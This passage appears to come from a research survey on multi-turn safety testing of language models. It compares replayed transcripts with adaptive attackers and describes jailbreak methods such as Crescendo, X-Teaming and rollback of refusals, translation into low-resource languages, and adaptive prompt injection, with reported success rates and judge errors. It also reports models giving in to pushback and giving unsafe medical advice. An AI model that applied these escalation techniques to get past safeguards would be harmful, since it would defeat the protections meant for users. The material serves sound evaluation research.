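A developer who wants to know what the model would do after its own harmful replies needs *b*. If a model recognises 60% of the insertions and never fails in those cases, but fails in 20% of the others, its overall failure rate is 8%. A second model that recognises none of them and fails 10% of the time scores worse, even though it is half as likely to continue from a history that it takes as its own. If Opus 4.5 did recognise 88% of the misconduct transcripts, only about 60 of the 500 would measure *b*.

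Recognition doesn't always make a model look safer, because *a* can also be high. Opus 4.5 went along with 28% of the reply openings despite flagging them afterwards, and a model might treat a history it disowns as fiction or as somebody else's responsibility. In one experiment, a system prompt that warned Opus 4.5 that some of its text might have been inserted raised resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points. But the prompt also told it to refuse to be steered by such text, so the instruction may have contributed as much to the increase as the suspicion did.

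A model that resists inserted text without detecting the insertion is easier to interpret. It may be giving its usual answer, and its low failure rate would then reflect a stable disposition. Several results fit this explanation. The more consistently Opus 4.5 had preferred an option beforehand, the more it resisted text arguing for the other one, while its detection rate hardly changed. On 331 questions about ethics and AI misconduct, its resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced detection accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected, it blamed the question or called the inserted answer its own mistake, and almost never said that someone else had written the answer.

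Even stable behaviour may not carry over fully to a model's own mistakes. A model would rarely write a reply that goes against a strong preference, so its own bad replies probably occur more often where its preferences are weak. Opus 4.5 was easiest to sway on those questions. A tester who inserts replies that the model would almost never give may therefore overestimate how well it recovers from its own bad replies.

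### What providers still allow

Access to these methods varies by model and provider. The researchers tried 75 combinations of the two through OpenRouter, a service that connects to many companies' models, and only 23 reliably continued a reply that the tester had begun.

Recent Claude models return an error if the tester supplies the start of the reply, and Anthropic's *Migration guide* recommends instructions in the system prompt instead. Some software hides this error. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes a toolkit for building agents that now adds a user message when a conversation ends with an assistant message the model can't continue. A tester who meant to supply the start of a reply would then be supplying a past turn, possibly without knowing it. Opus 4.5 detected 35% of supplied reply openings and 9% of supplied past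 turns, so results from the two aren't interchangeable.

Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains that testers can send a Claude model's blocks of private reasoning back to it but can't write their own, because each block carries a cryptographic signature showing that Claude produced it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, developers never see the raw reasoning of those two models, only a summary or an empty field.

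Moving a conversation to another model can remove the original model's reasoning. Anthropic warns that most other models ignore reasoning blocks from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without returning an error. Fable 5.1 can read blocks from Fable 5 and earlier Claude models, but Anthropic notes that none of those models can read Fable 5.1's. A tester can therefore replay a Fable 5 conversation to Fable 5.1 with the reasoning included, but not the reverse.

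The check on edited histories also affects tests that change the model's instructions partway through. According to LiteLLM's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide for a library that connects to many providers, changing the system prompt or the tools mid-conversation causes an error on newer accounts. To repeat Menon and colleagues' goal-switching experiment with Fable 5.1 on such an account, a tester would have to leave out the earlier reasoning. Rollback should still work, because deleting the latest exchange doesn't change anything before the remaining blocks.

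### What a transcript without reasoning leaves out

A transcript of visible text omits the model's earlier reasoning. In the riddle test, a model that reasons before setting the riddle has probably written the answer in that reasoning. If its input at the last turn includes the reasoning, it has the answer it is supposed to withhold. If the input includes only the visible riddle, the model has to solve the riddle again, and it may pass the test because it gets the answer wrong.

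In a safety test, the missing reasoning might include a suspicion about the user, a decision to give only general information, or a plan to mislead. Losing the suspicion could make the model more likely to fail at the last turn, while losing the plan could make it less likely. The reasoning is missing from inserted conversations, and also from a model's own conversations if a tester saves only the visible text and replays it to the same model.

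How much this matters depends on the model. AWS's *Extended thinking* describes how the interface automatically ignored reasoning from previous turns with older Claude models, so a transcript of the visible text contained everything the model would normally have seen. Anthropic now turns reasoning on by default for Claude 5 and later models, and developers can't turn it off for Fable 5.1. The same text-only transcript can therefore be complete for an older model but incomplete for its successor, which may explain some of the difference between their scores.

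## What do adaptive testers find that recorded conversations miss?

In an adaptive test, the tested model writes all its own replies, so it has no inserted text to notice. The tester can also try another approach when one doesn't work, and may find failures that a recording would miss. The benefit depends on the task. In the closest published comparison, testers that learned from the target model made it fail about ten times as often as existing test cases did on one task, but less often than those test cases on another.

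### The adaptive loop

Most adaptive tests repeat the same few steps. In the earlier riddle test, they would be:

1. The tester sets a goal, which is to get the answer before the third guess.
2. The tester makes a plan, such as asking for stronger and stronger hints.
3. The tester writes a user line.
4. The tested model replies.
5. A judge scores the reply.
6. The tester chooses the next move: continue with the plan, reword the last line, delete the exchange and try again, or change the plan.
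7. The test stops when the judge finds a failure or the tester runs out of turns.

A recording also has a goal and a plan behind it, but it has no sixth step.

The usual historical starting point is Crescendo, an attack method that Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) tested on ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. It opens with a harmless general question and escalates gradually by referring back to the model's replies, which makes the attack hard to reuse as a script with another model. The researchers also built a tool that automates the method. Later work breaks such attacks into parts to see which steps matter. *MT-JailBench* (2026), for example, splits them into five modules, one of which controls the next move.

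The meaning of a "turn" also depends on what the tester does next. In Zhang and colleagues' adaptive test, the tester reworded its last message in 83.5% of cases and moved the conversation forward in only 16.4%. A five-turn result from this test therefore mostly measures repeated attempts at much the same request, whereas each turn in Crescendo is meant to move the conversation closer to the final request.

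The stopping rule also affects attack success rates. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends stating the maximum number of turns, whether each trial starts a new conversation, and whether an attack succeeds with one harmful reply or only when the model completes a harmful task. Without these details, two success rates may not measure the same thing.

### What rollback does to the history

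When a tester uses rollback to delete a model's refusals, the remaining replies are still on-policy because the model wrote them, but the tester chose which ones to keep. If the model refused twice to give a hint and gave one on the third try, its history contains only the hint. The model might rarely produce such a compliant history in one uninterrupted conversation.

With enough rollback, an adaptive test resembles a replay of successful recordings. In the earlier worked example, allowing three tries per hint raised the failure rate from 7.2% to 34.5%. With ten tries the rate would be about 76%, and with unlimited tries it would reach 80%, the same as in the replay that kept only successful recordings. The histories would be just as selectively chosen, though their style wouldn't reveal this because they would still be in the model's own words.

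Dou and Yang (2026), in *AJAR*, tested a framework in which a language model runs existing attack methods and can edit the conversation that the target sees. They used it to run X-Teaming, an automated attack method, on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024. Each attack had at most seven turns, with up to three retries per turn. X-Teaming succeeded on 76% of the requests under AJAR and 65% in its original form. Attack programs often pick the best of several attempts, but the failed ones remain in the conversation that the target sees. AJAR can remove them by rolling the conversation back to an earlier point.

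AJAR succeeded on 47 requests where the original failed, and failed on 25 where the original succeeded. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would occur in only about one in a hundred experiments. In 36 of the 47 cases, AJAR used rollback before it succeeded. Dou and Yang conclude that refusals left in the conversation make the model more guarded, so deleting them helps. That is plausible, but they report no run of AJAR without rollback. The tester uses rollback when the model refuses, so rollback would appear often in difficult cases even if another part of AJAR was responsible for the extra successes.

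Rollback also hides how many attempts the tester made. Seven turns with three retries each can involve more than 20 attempts, but the final transcript shows only seven. A tester who publishes only that transcript leaves out evidence of how hard the model was to break.

### Attacks on a model with tools

Dou and Yang then gave the target model simulated tools, as an agent would have, and repeated the attacks. A recorded chat contains no tool calls, so replaying one can't show how tools would affect the result. The last two columns in this table count the requests whose result changed when the model had tools.

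| Attack method | Text only | With tools | Successes gained | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 51.0% | 56.0% | 42 | 32 |
| Crescendo | 91.0% | 78.0% | 11 | 37 |
| X-Teaming | 76.0% | 55.5% | 23 | 64 |

The falls for Crescendo and X-Teaming are too large to be chance, so tools probably made this model harder to attack with those two methods. Tools had no clear effect with ActorAttack. The rise there may well be chance, since a split at least as uneven as 42 to 32 would occur about three times in ten if tools made no difference.

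Dou and Yang suggest that Crescendo and X-Teaming depend on a continuous conversation, which tool calls interrupt, whereas ActorAttack prepares more in advance by planning roles. They didn't test this explanation. The methods' rates aren't directly comparable because Crescendo was scored with a different prompt. Still, each method gained some successes and lost others, so results from a text-only test can be wrong about which harmful requests an agent will carry out, even when the overall rate is similar.

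### Existing test cases against testers that learn

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* comes closest to a direct comparison between static and adaptive tests. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Stanford tested five models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters on three tasks:

- **Self-affirmation:** the model gives a correct answer, the user disputes it, and the model fails if it admits a mistake it didn't make. The 73 cases come from MT-Bench-101, a benchmark of conversational skills.
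- **Inference memory:** the user mentions a preference or restriction early on, and the model fails if it later ignores it, for example by recommending shrimp to someone with a shellfish allergy. The 20 cases come from MultiChallenge, another conversation benchmark.
- **Jailbreaking:** the tester tries to get the model to produce one of 574 harmful texts from AdvBench, a standard collection.

The researchers compared five ways of writing the user's lines. The simplest used the benchmark's existing lines. In the second, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, wrote new lines from a description of the goal. For the third, they trained Qwen3-4B on 140,000 past conversations with real users, including replies from each target model, but gave it no practice at the three tasks.

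The last two methods used reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B wrote lines for the target model, received a reward when they produced the failure or came close, and gradually changed how it wrote. In one version it wrote a single user line, and in the other it wrote two, with the target's reply in between. Averaging the published results over the five models gives these success rates:

| User's lines | Self-affirmation | Inference memory | Jailbreaking |
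|---|---|---|---|
| Existing benchmark | 4.4% | 25.0% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B, instructions only | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on past conversations | 10.4% | 0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, learned from the target, one line | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, learned from the target, two lines | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

The paper's headline averages are 45%, 19% and 77%. They are calculated from the better-performing of the two learning methods for each model, so the self-affirmation and jailbreaking figures are slightly higher than either method's own average.

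The learning testers succeed most clearly on self-affirmation. The benchmark cases, which date from February 2024, still made Mistral 7B fail 20.6% of the time but found no failures in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B or Qwen3 14B. The one-line tester made those three models fail between 35% and 52% of the time, so they still gave in to users despite their near-perfect scores on the old cases.

The old cases were also much gentler. About 85% of them were polite suggestions of another answer or questions about whether the model was sure. The one-line tester learned to be more forceful, and it settled on one approach for each model. It flatly told Llama that it was wrong and demanded an admission, and it gave Mistral a different answer as fact. In one case, Mistral agreed that Canada was the largest country, then gave areas of about 10 million square kilometres for Canada and 17 million for Russia.

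Anyone could now put those approaches in a script. The one-line tester never saw how the target reacted to its line within a conversation, and the target's first answer often came from the benchmark, so many of its tests were what this report calls full replays, with a better last user line. Its advantage came from practising on the target beforehand, so the result supports updating test cases more strongly than it supports reacting during a conversation.

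For self-affirmation, that practice took about 7,000 attempts on each target model, as the one-line tester went through 73 cases three times and made 32 attempts at each case every time. It was then tested on the same 73 cases. It hadn't just memorised them, since practising on a single case still gave a success rate of about 30% against Mistral. The benchmark's lines were not practised on the target models.

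On inference memory, the existing cases found more failures than the two-line tester in three of the five models, at 35% to 40% compared with 20% to 25%. They found fewer in Qwen3 14B and 32B, with one failure in 20. The paper's summary that existing cases find "few or even no failure cases" doesn't fit this task. MultiChallenge aimed its questions at the leading models of the time, and a 4-billion-parameter model may not be able to write harder ones. The averages are rough because there were only 20 cases.

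The target started with no history in the jailbreaking test, so the one-line tester was making a single-turn attack, and its 77% success rate isn't really evidence about multi-turn testing. Adding a second line lowered the success rate on four of the five models, in one case from 96% to 30%. The researchers think that longer conversations make it harder for the tester to learn which line caused a success, and that Qwen3-4B starts out favouring direct approaches. This part of the comparison also didn't include an existing multi-turn benchmark.

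What a tester learns from one model may not work on another. Of the three testers the researchers compared on self-affirmation, the one trained against Mistral had the highest success rate on its own target but the lowest on the others. The targets were also small, ran with any reasoning turned off, and could write at most 128 tokens per reply, so the rates may be quite different for current models.

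### Other comparisons with static tests

Some comparisons exaggerate the gap by testing adaptive attacks on cases that are easier to attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Some defences with low failure rates against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. But the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on 40 that they already considered vulnerable, because running the adaptive attacks on every case cost too much. Part of the difference must come from this choice of cases.

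Refusals can also complicate the comparison. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed disguises for harmful requests almost never worked, while adaptive search did much better. It also found that Fable 5 looked more robust to adaptive search than Opus 4.8 largely because Fable 5 declined to engage.

Zhang and colleagues also compare static and dynamic safety tests. They examine whether a model may have seen the prompts in training and how varied the prompts are, not how many failures each test finds. To look for signs of exposure in training, they measure the perplexity of the models' replies, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. This evidence is indirect, because a reply can be predictable even if the model has not seen the prompt.

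They measured variety as the share of five-word sequences in the prompts that are distinct. In samples of 500 prompts, the share was 97% for their adaptive test, 95% for a static set called Do-Not-Answer and 82% for AdvBench. Over the full sets, it was 92% for both their test and Do-Not-Answer. They compared only opening lines, because the static sets had just one turn. The results support generating fresh opening questions, but can't show what the tester gained by reacting to replies.

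### Repeated attempts on a model without memory

Jain and colleagues isolate the effect of the tester's adaptation by removing the tested model's memory. Their *Adaptive Adversaries* benchmark has 21 scenarios, each with a task for the model and material that an attacker controls. In one, the model decides which papers a conference should accept, and the attacker writes the authors' response to the reviews. The model fails if it accepts a particular paper whose scores are too low.

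The attacker is another language model and has up to 15 rounds. After each round it sees the model's output and whether the attack worked, but the tested model starts a new conversation every time. The rounds are therefore separate attempts, and the tested model's earlier replies can't influence its later ones. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 attacks altogether. The table gives the share of attacks that had succeeded by each round:

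| Last round counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that scored only the attackers' first lines would have found almost nothing. The rates were still rising at the 15-round limit, so those figures aren't the most an attacker could achieve. Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher 15-round range, 8.3% to 19.0%, in the abstract of the conference version. Opus and GPT-5.4 also swap places between rounds 10 and 15, though the difference between them is small enough to be chance.

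The extra attempts alone don't explain the rise. In three of the scenarios, the researchers compared attackers that could see their earlier attempts with attackers that couldn't, and gave both 15 tries. The attackers that could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 attacks, and the others in none. This is good evidence that the attackers learned something from the replies, at least in these scenarios.

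They also let the tested model remember the earlier rounds, which lowered the attack success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. The remembered history consisted mainly of failed attacks, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that models become less safe as their history grows. It fits Dou and Yang's view that visible refusals make a model more guarded, since starting a new conversation removes earlier refusals from view, as rolling back to the beginning would.

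Most of the average drop comes from one scenario, however. When the task was to list action items from a meeting, memory reduced successful attacks from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. In the other two scenarios combined, the number fell only from 18 to 16 of 36. The attacker's instructions also wrongly described the model as having no memory. When the researchers corrected them, the success rate fell further, to 14.8%, so the attacks weren't failing just because the instructions were wrong.

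Success rates also varied by attacker, with Opus succeeding in 16.8% of its attacks, Gemini in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. A low rate from a single attacker may reflect that attacker more than the tested model, especially because some models refuse to write attacks.

### Replaying the attacks that worked

Jain and colleagues next replayed the attacker's lines from 62 successful attacks, unchanged, three times on each of the three models. A sequence worked again 67.2% of the time on the model it had originally broken, and 11.8% of the time on the other two.

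Even on the same model, about a third of the replays failed to reproduce a weakness that the live attacker had already found. Both the original attack and the replay sent each line to a fresh conversation, so the replays can't have failed because a line referred to an earlier reply that was now missing. Models' answers vary from run to run, and the replay also used a slightly stricter scoring rule.

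The 11.8% average combines very different results. Attacks that had broken GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks that had broken Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. GPT-5.4 would therefore have looked very robust to a developer who tested it by replaying attacks recorded on Gemini. Yet live attackers broke it in 9.5% of attacks, including many that started with lines that didn't work. The replay and live success rates aren't directly comparable, because the replay used only attacks that had already succeeded somewhere, but the replay did miss weaknesses specific to GPT-5.4.

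### When a model fails and whether it recovers

A recording that fixes all the earlier replies can't show whether the tested model would reach a dangerous point by itself, at which turn, or after how many tries. It also can't show whether the model would recover from its own failure. Testing with a scripted user can answer some of these questions for one fixed set of lines. An adaptive tester can also measure how much effort it takes to find lines that make the model fail.

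The turn at which a model first fails can be studied in the same way as survival times in medicine. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) does this for models that start with a correct answer and face up to eight attempts to change it. If S(t) is the share of conversations with no failure up to turn t, the hazard is the chance of failing at turn t among those that have survived so far:

Hazard at turn t = 1 − S(t) ÷ S(t − 1)

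Applying this to Zhang and colleagues' published results without an added system prompt gives the following hazards:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.3% | 18.3% | 13.4% | 25.8% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 15.0% | 24.1% | 19.1% | 14.4% | 21.7% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 16.2% | 10.3% | 14.2% | 10.1% | 7.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 3.9% |

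The total share of failed conversations rises at every turn, but the hazard, which is the chance that a conversation fails at a given turn if it hasn't failed already, doesn't rise steadily for any of these models. Most of the increase could therefore come from giving the tester more chances. Still, a model could be weakening without its hazard rising, because the easiest cases fail first and the remaining ones are harder. Testing only the first turn would have missed a difference between Qwen2.5-Plus and ChatGPT-4o. Their failure rates were almost the same at that turn, but by the fifth, 65% of Qwen's conversations had failed, compared with 46% of ChatGPT-4o's.

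The same thing happened with medical advice in *TAF-MED* (2026), where models answered three messages from users who intended to treat themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe guidance in its first reply less often than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%). But Gemini later gave unsafe guidance in 96.2% of the conversations it had begun safely, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

Many adaptive tests stop at the first failure, so they can't measure whether a model recovers. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* continued past the first failure, for up to 51 replies. Its tester was a second copy of the tested model, instructed to keep pursuing a harmful request. Across three models and two requests, the share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at the sixth and 15–44% at the fifty-first. Unlike the share of conversations without a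 failure, this share can rise again when models recover, so its fall shows that new failures outnumbered recoveries. The study used only two requests and one automated judge, so the exact rates may not hold more widely.

In *TAF-MED*, the share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first message to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. The published counts imply that at least 623 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply did not have an unsafe third reply, so models recovered in at least 24% of them. Even so, 71.6% of all conversations contained unsafe guidance at some point, and the user had already read it before any later safe reply.

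*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) distinguishes a temporary recovery, after which the model fails again, from an absolute one, which lasts until the end of the conversation. The length of the test partly determines which one a tester records. If a model recovers at the third turn and fails again at the sixth, a tester would record an absolute recovery in a five-turn test but a temporary one in a ten-turn test.

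## How much of the difference comes from more attempts or a different judge?

An adaptive tester usually gets several tries at each request, whereas a full replay allows one. The judge also reads more replies in adaptive testing, and the two tests may use different judges. The extra tries or the differences in judging could each raise the attack success rate even if reacting to the model's replies didn't help. Both effects are large enough to change which attack looks strongest, although testers that react to replies still tend to do better when they get no extra tries.

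### What more tries do to a score

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *K* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each try has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though the model is no weaker on the tenth try than on the first.

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its automated attack had a success rate of 86% over five turns and 35% in single-turn attempts. It attributes the difference to gradual steering and to the model's defences wearing down. But if the single-turn attack had one try per request, five unconnected tries could have reached 88% without either effect.

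That 88% is the most that independent tries could give, because the formula assumes that all requests are equally hard. If they aren't, extra tries help less. The table shows three sets of requests that all have an average success rate of 10% on the first try:

| Tries per request | Every request works 10% of the time | A fifth work half the time, the rest never | A tenth always work, the rest never |
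|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% | 10% |

A tester therefore can't work out from a one-try average what ten tries would give. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests from two Llama 2 models. The one-try success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of working instead of almost none.

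The tries also have to differ from each other. If the tester repeats the same text to a model that always gives the same reply, ten tries provide no more information than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of tries. In its main experiments, the typical ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

It also describes a way to compare tests with different numbers of tries, if the testers saved every try. Suppose that 2 of 20 saved tries at a request succeeded. Five tries chosen at random from the 20 would include a success 45% of the time, so the tester can report 45% as the five-try result for that request. The method works only when each try is a separate conversation, because successive turns in one conversation depend on the replies before them.

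### Asking again without an attack

The obvious control for an attack that gets many tries is to make the plain request equally often, but researchers often leave this out. One large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods gave each method about 50 tries per request but tried each plain request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 plain requests from that study and sent each one to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a very high temperature. Their judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 88% on this model, and most of the others scored below 60%. Because the two studies used different judges, the gap between 83% and 88% is weak evidence that the best jailbreak outperformed repeated plain requests.

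Some of those successes weren't harmful, though. One of the 160 requests asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar experiment with 50 requests from AdvBench, which are more plainly harmful. When they asked Llama 2 7B each request once, none of the three judges they tried found a success. They then asked each request 100 times at the default temperature of the software they used, without changing a word:

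| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching (no listed refusal phrase in the reply) | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 50% |
| One researcher's informal reading | About 42% |

More attempts could explain the rise from 0%. If a model fails on none of 50 single tries, its failure rate could still be as high as 6% per try, and a rate of only 0.7% would be enough to produce at least one failure in 100 tries for half the requests. A full replay that samples one reply per case can also miss failure rates this low.

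Both experiments used small models from 2023 and single questions, so they don't show that resampling would match a good multi-turn attack on a current model. The evidence on that is mixed. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports average success rates of 20% to 41% for single-turn methods, 22% to 38% for untrained multi-turn methods, and 65% to 87% for trained multi-turn methods. Extra turns alone therefore seem to have added little, although the methods made different numbers of calls to the target. The trained methods did far better, and the best of them made about as many calls as its rivals or far fewer. But some were trained against the same models they were scored on, and the success rates leave out the attempts made during training.

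Jain and colleagues' experiment with memoryless targets is better evidence that reacting to replies helps, because attackers that could see their earlier attempts did much better than those that had the same number of tries but couldn't.

Comparisons that use different requests for the two kinds of test can't settle the question. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells AI security products. Multi-turn attack success rates ranged from 55 percentage points above the single-turn rate, for Gemini 3 Pro, to 35 points below it, for Amazon's Nova Lite. If the multi-turn test had only added tries to the same requests, no model's rate should have fallen much. But the single-turn rates come from 2,006 prompts per model and the multi-turn rates from a separate set of attacks, so the differences combine the effects of turns and material. The report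 also doesn't compare replayed conversations with interactive ones.

### Multi-turn attacks on equal terms

Changing the number of tries can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, another small model, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack called DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one try, while one called rewriting succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both had up to five tries, DeepInception reached 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Rewriting also had one starting point instead of five in the second comparison, which may explain part of its fall.

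*MT-JailBench* applies the same idea to five multi-turn attacks. It divides each one into five modules, so that researchers can swap one and keep the rest:

- **Attack strategy:** the overall plan, such as a persona or a sequence of topics.
- **Prompt generation:** the module that writes the user's lines, either all in advance or one at a time after reading each reply.
- **Prompt refinement:** the module that rewords a line after it fails.
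- **Flow control:** the rules for continuing, retrying, going back, restarting or stopping.
- **Evaluation function:** the judge.

The researchers first ran each attack on 159 HarmBench requests with its original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. Then they gave all five the same limits: ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that counted a success only if three judges agreed. The results for GPT-5 were:

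| Attack | Own judge, up to 50 exchanges | Own judge, up to 10 | All three judges, up to 50 | All three judges, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Under the original conditions, Crescendo comes last, 57 points behind the leader. With equal budgets and judges, it comes second, and only 18 points separate the best attack from the worst. The judge mattered more than the budget for three of the five attacks. Foot-in-the-Door lost 6 points when it had fewer exchanges and 59 when all three judges had to agree. That rule may reject some real successes, because one lenient or confused judge can veto them, so the absolute success rates in the last two columns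 aren't necessarily more accurate.

The researchers started with Crescendo and replaced one module at a time with a version from another attack to find out which modules matter. Prompt generation caused most of the variation, while refinement and flow control had moderate effects. They kept the best version at each stage, so the order of the replacements may have affected the result.

Of the five attacks, only Crescendo and X-Teaming write each line based on the conversation so far. The other three plan their lines in advance and reword them if they fail. With equal budgets and all three judges, both Crescendo and X-Teaming beat the best planned attack on all four models tested, the weaker of the two by 4 to 19 points. This suggests that adapting to the conversation helps beyond the extra attempts that usually come with it. However, the attacks differ in other ways too, so the comparison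 doesn't isolate this effect.

Another experiment in the same study supports a narrower version of the resampling objection. The researchers ran up to 15 complete attacks on each request. Crescendo's generator repeated one fixed strategy with random variation in the wording, while X-Teaming's generator planned a new strategy each time. Their success rates were similar. Repeating one strategy can therefore work about as well as inventing new ones, but each repetition was still a whole adaptive conversation. None of these comparisons shows whether asking a single question many times could replace the conversation.

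### Judge errors grow with the number of replies

A judge can miss real failures and flag safe replies by mistake. For a test with one reply per case, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected score as:

Reported rate = (share of real failures caught) × (true failure rate) + (share of safe replies flagged) × (1 − true failure rate)

They give an example in which two models both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the reported failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe replies, but catches 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe replies. Developers who know only the judge's overall accuracy would conclude that the second model was less safe.

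The judges in the study by Nguyen and colleagues disagreed far more than this about some attacks. One attack translates a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu, and then translates the reply back into English. Keyword matching gave it a 96% success rate across three models, but Qwen3-30B gave it 2.7%. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final replies and found that 31 had translated the request instead of answering it. These contained no refusal, so keyword matching counted them as successes. Qwen3-30B was the more lenient judge of DeepInception, giving it a 37% success rate while the trained classifier gave it 0%, so a tester can't correct for the choice of judge by assuming that one is always stricter.

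These errors matter more in an adaptive test because the judge has more chances to make them. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies and its mistakes are independent. A model that never fails would have a measured failure rate of 2% on a full replay with one reply per case. In a test that scores ten replies per case and counts a case as failed if any reply is flagged, the rate would be 18%, and with 100 replies it would be 87%. Using the same judge for both designs therefore doesn't remove the error from the comparison. Requiring two or more judges to agree reduces false alarms, but only if the judges tend to make different mistakes.

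An early mistake by the judge can also change the rest of the conversation. If the tester stops as soon as the judge reports a failure, a false alarm at the second turn ends the test before any real failure can occur. The conversation's score may still happen to be right if the model would have failed later, but the record of how and when it failed will be wrong.

### When the tester is the weak part

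A low success rate can also mean that the tester wasn't suited to the model. A further comparison in *MT-JailBench* controlled the budgets and used a single judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 30.8% of requests against Crescendo but only 3.1% against X-Teaming, while GPT-5 failed on 25.2% and 32.7% respectively. A developer who used only Crescendo would conclude that GPT-5 was slightly more robust than Claude, but with X-Teaming alone they would find that GPT-5 failed about ten times as often.

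Some models often refuse to write attacks. When Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tried GPT-4 as the attacker in *ADVERSA*, it declined about 85% of the requests. Owiredu-Ashley instead trained a version of Llama 3.1 70B for the job and ran it against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each model faced five harmful goals, with one conversation of up to ten rounds per goal.

Even this attacker refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini, and each refusal used up a round without an attack. Owiredu-Ashley describes these as three of Gemini's ten possible attack turns, but Gemini's five conversations lasted 8.2 rounds on average, or 41 in total. The refusals therefore affected about 7% of Gemini's rounds, much less than the 30% implied by three in ten.

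In earlier trial runs of 30 rounds, the attacker also stopped pursuing its goal, which Owiredu-Ashley calls attacker drift. After about 15 rounds, it began to copy the tested model's polite tone, and by rounds 20 to 30 it was thanking the model for its thoughtful insights. A judge would score all of the tested model's replies to these messages as safe, so a score based on the last reply could make the model look more robust the longer the conversation lasted. The attacker probably couldn't sustain the attack because it had been trained only on single-turn examples. For the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley cut the conversations to ten rounds and told the attacker not to copy the other model's tone.

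Four of the 15 conversations (26.7%) ended in a jailbreak. Three succeeded in the first round, before the attacker had seen any reply. Of the other 12, one succeeded after GPT-5.2 refused the first request and the attacker reworded it. In this small sample, most jailbreaks needed neither several turns nor adaptation, and the models' average scores didn't get worse after the second round. But the attacker was trained for single-turn attacks, so this is a poor test of whether sustained pressure works.

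Owiredu-Ashley also used the three tested models as judges, so each model helped score its own replies. A conversation counted as a jailbreak only if at least two judges gave the latest reply 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. All three judges agreed on the four jailbreaks. They mostly disagreed about whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which can't change the success rate. In several other rounds, however, one judge's score alone would have produced a different verdict from the panel's. None of the judges saw the earlier replies, so they could have missed harmful help spread over several turns.

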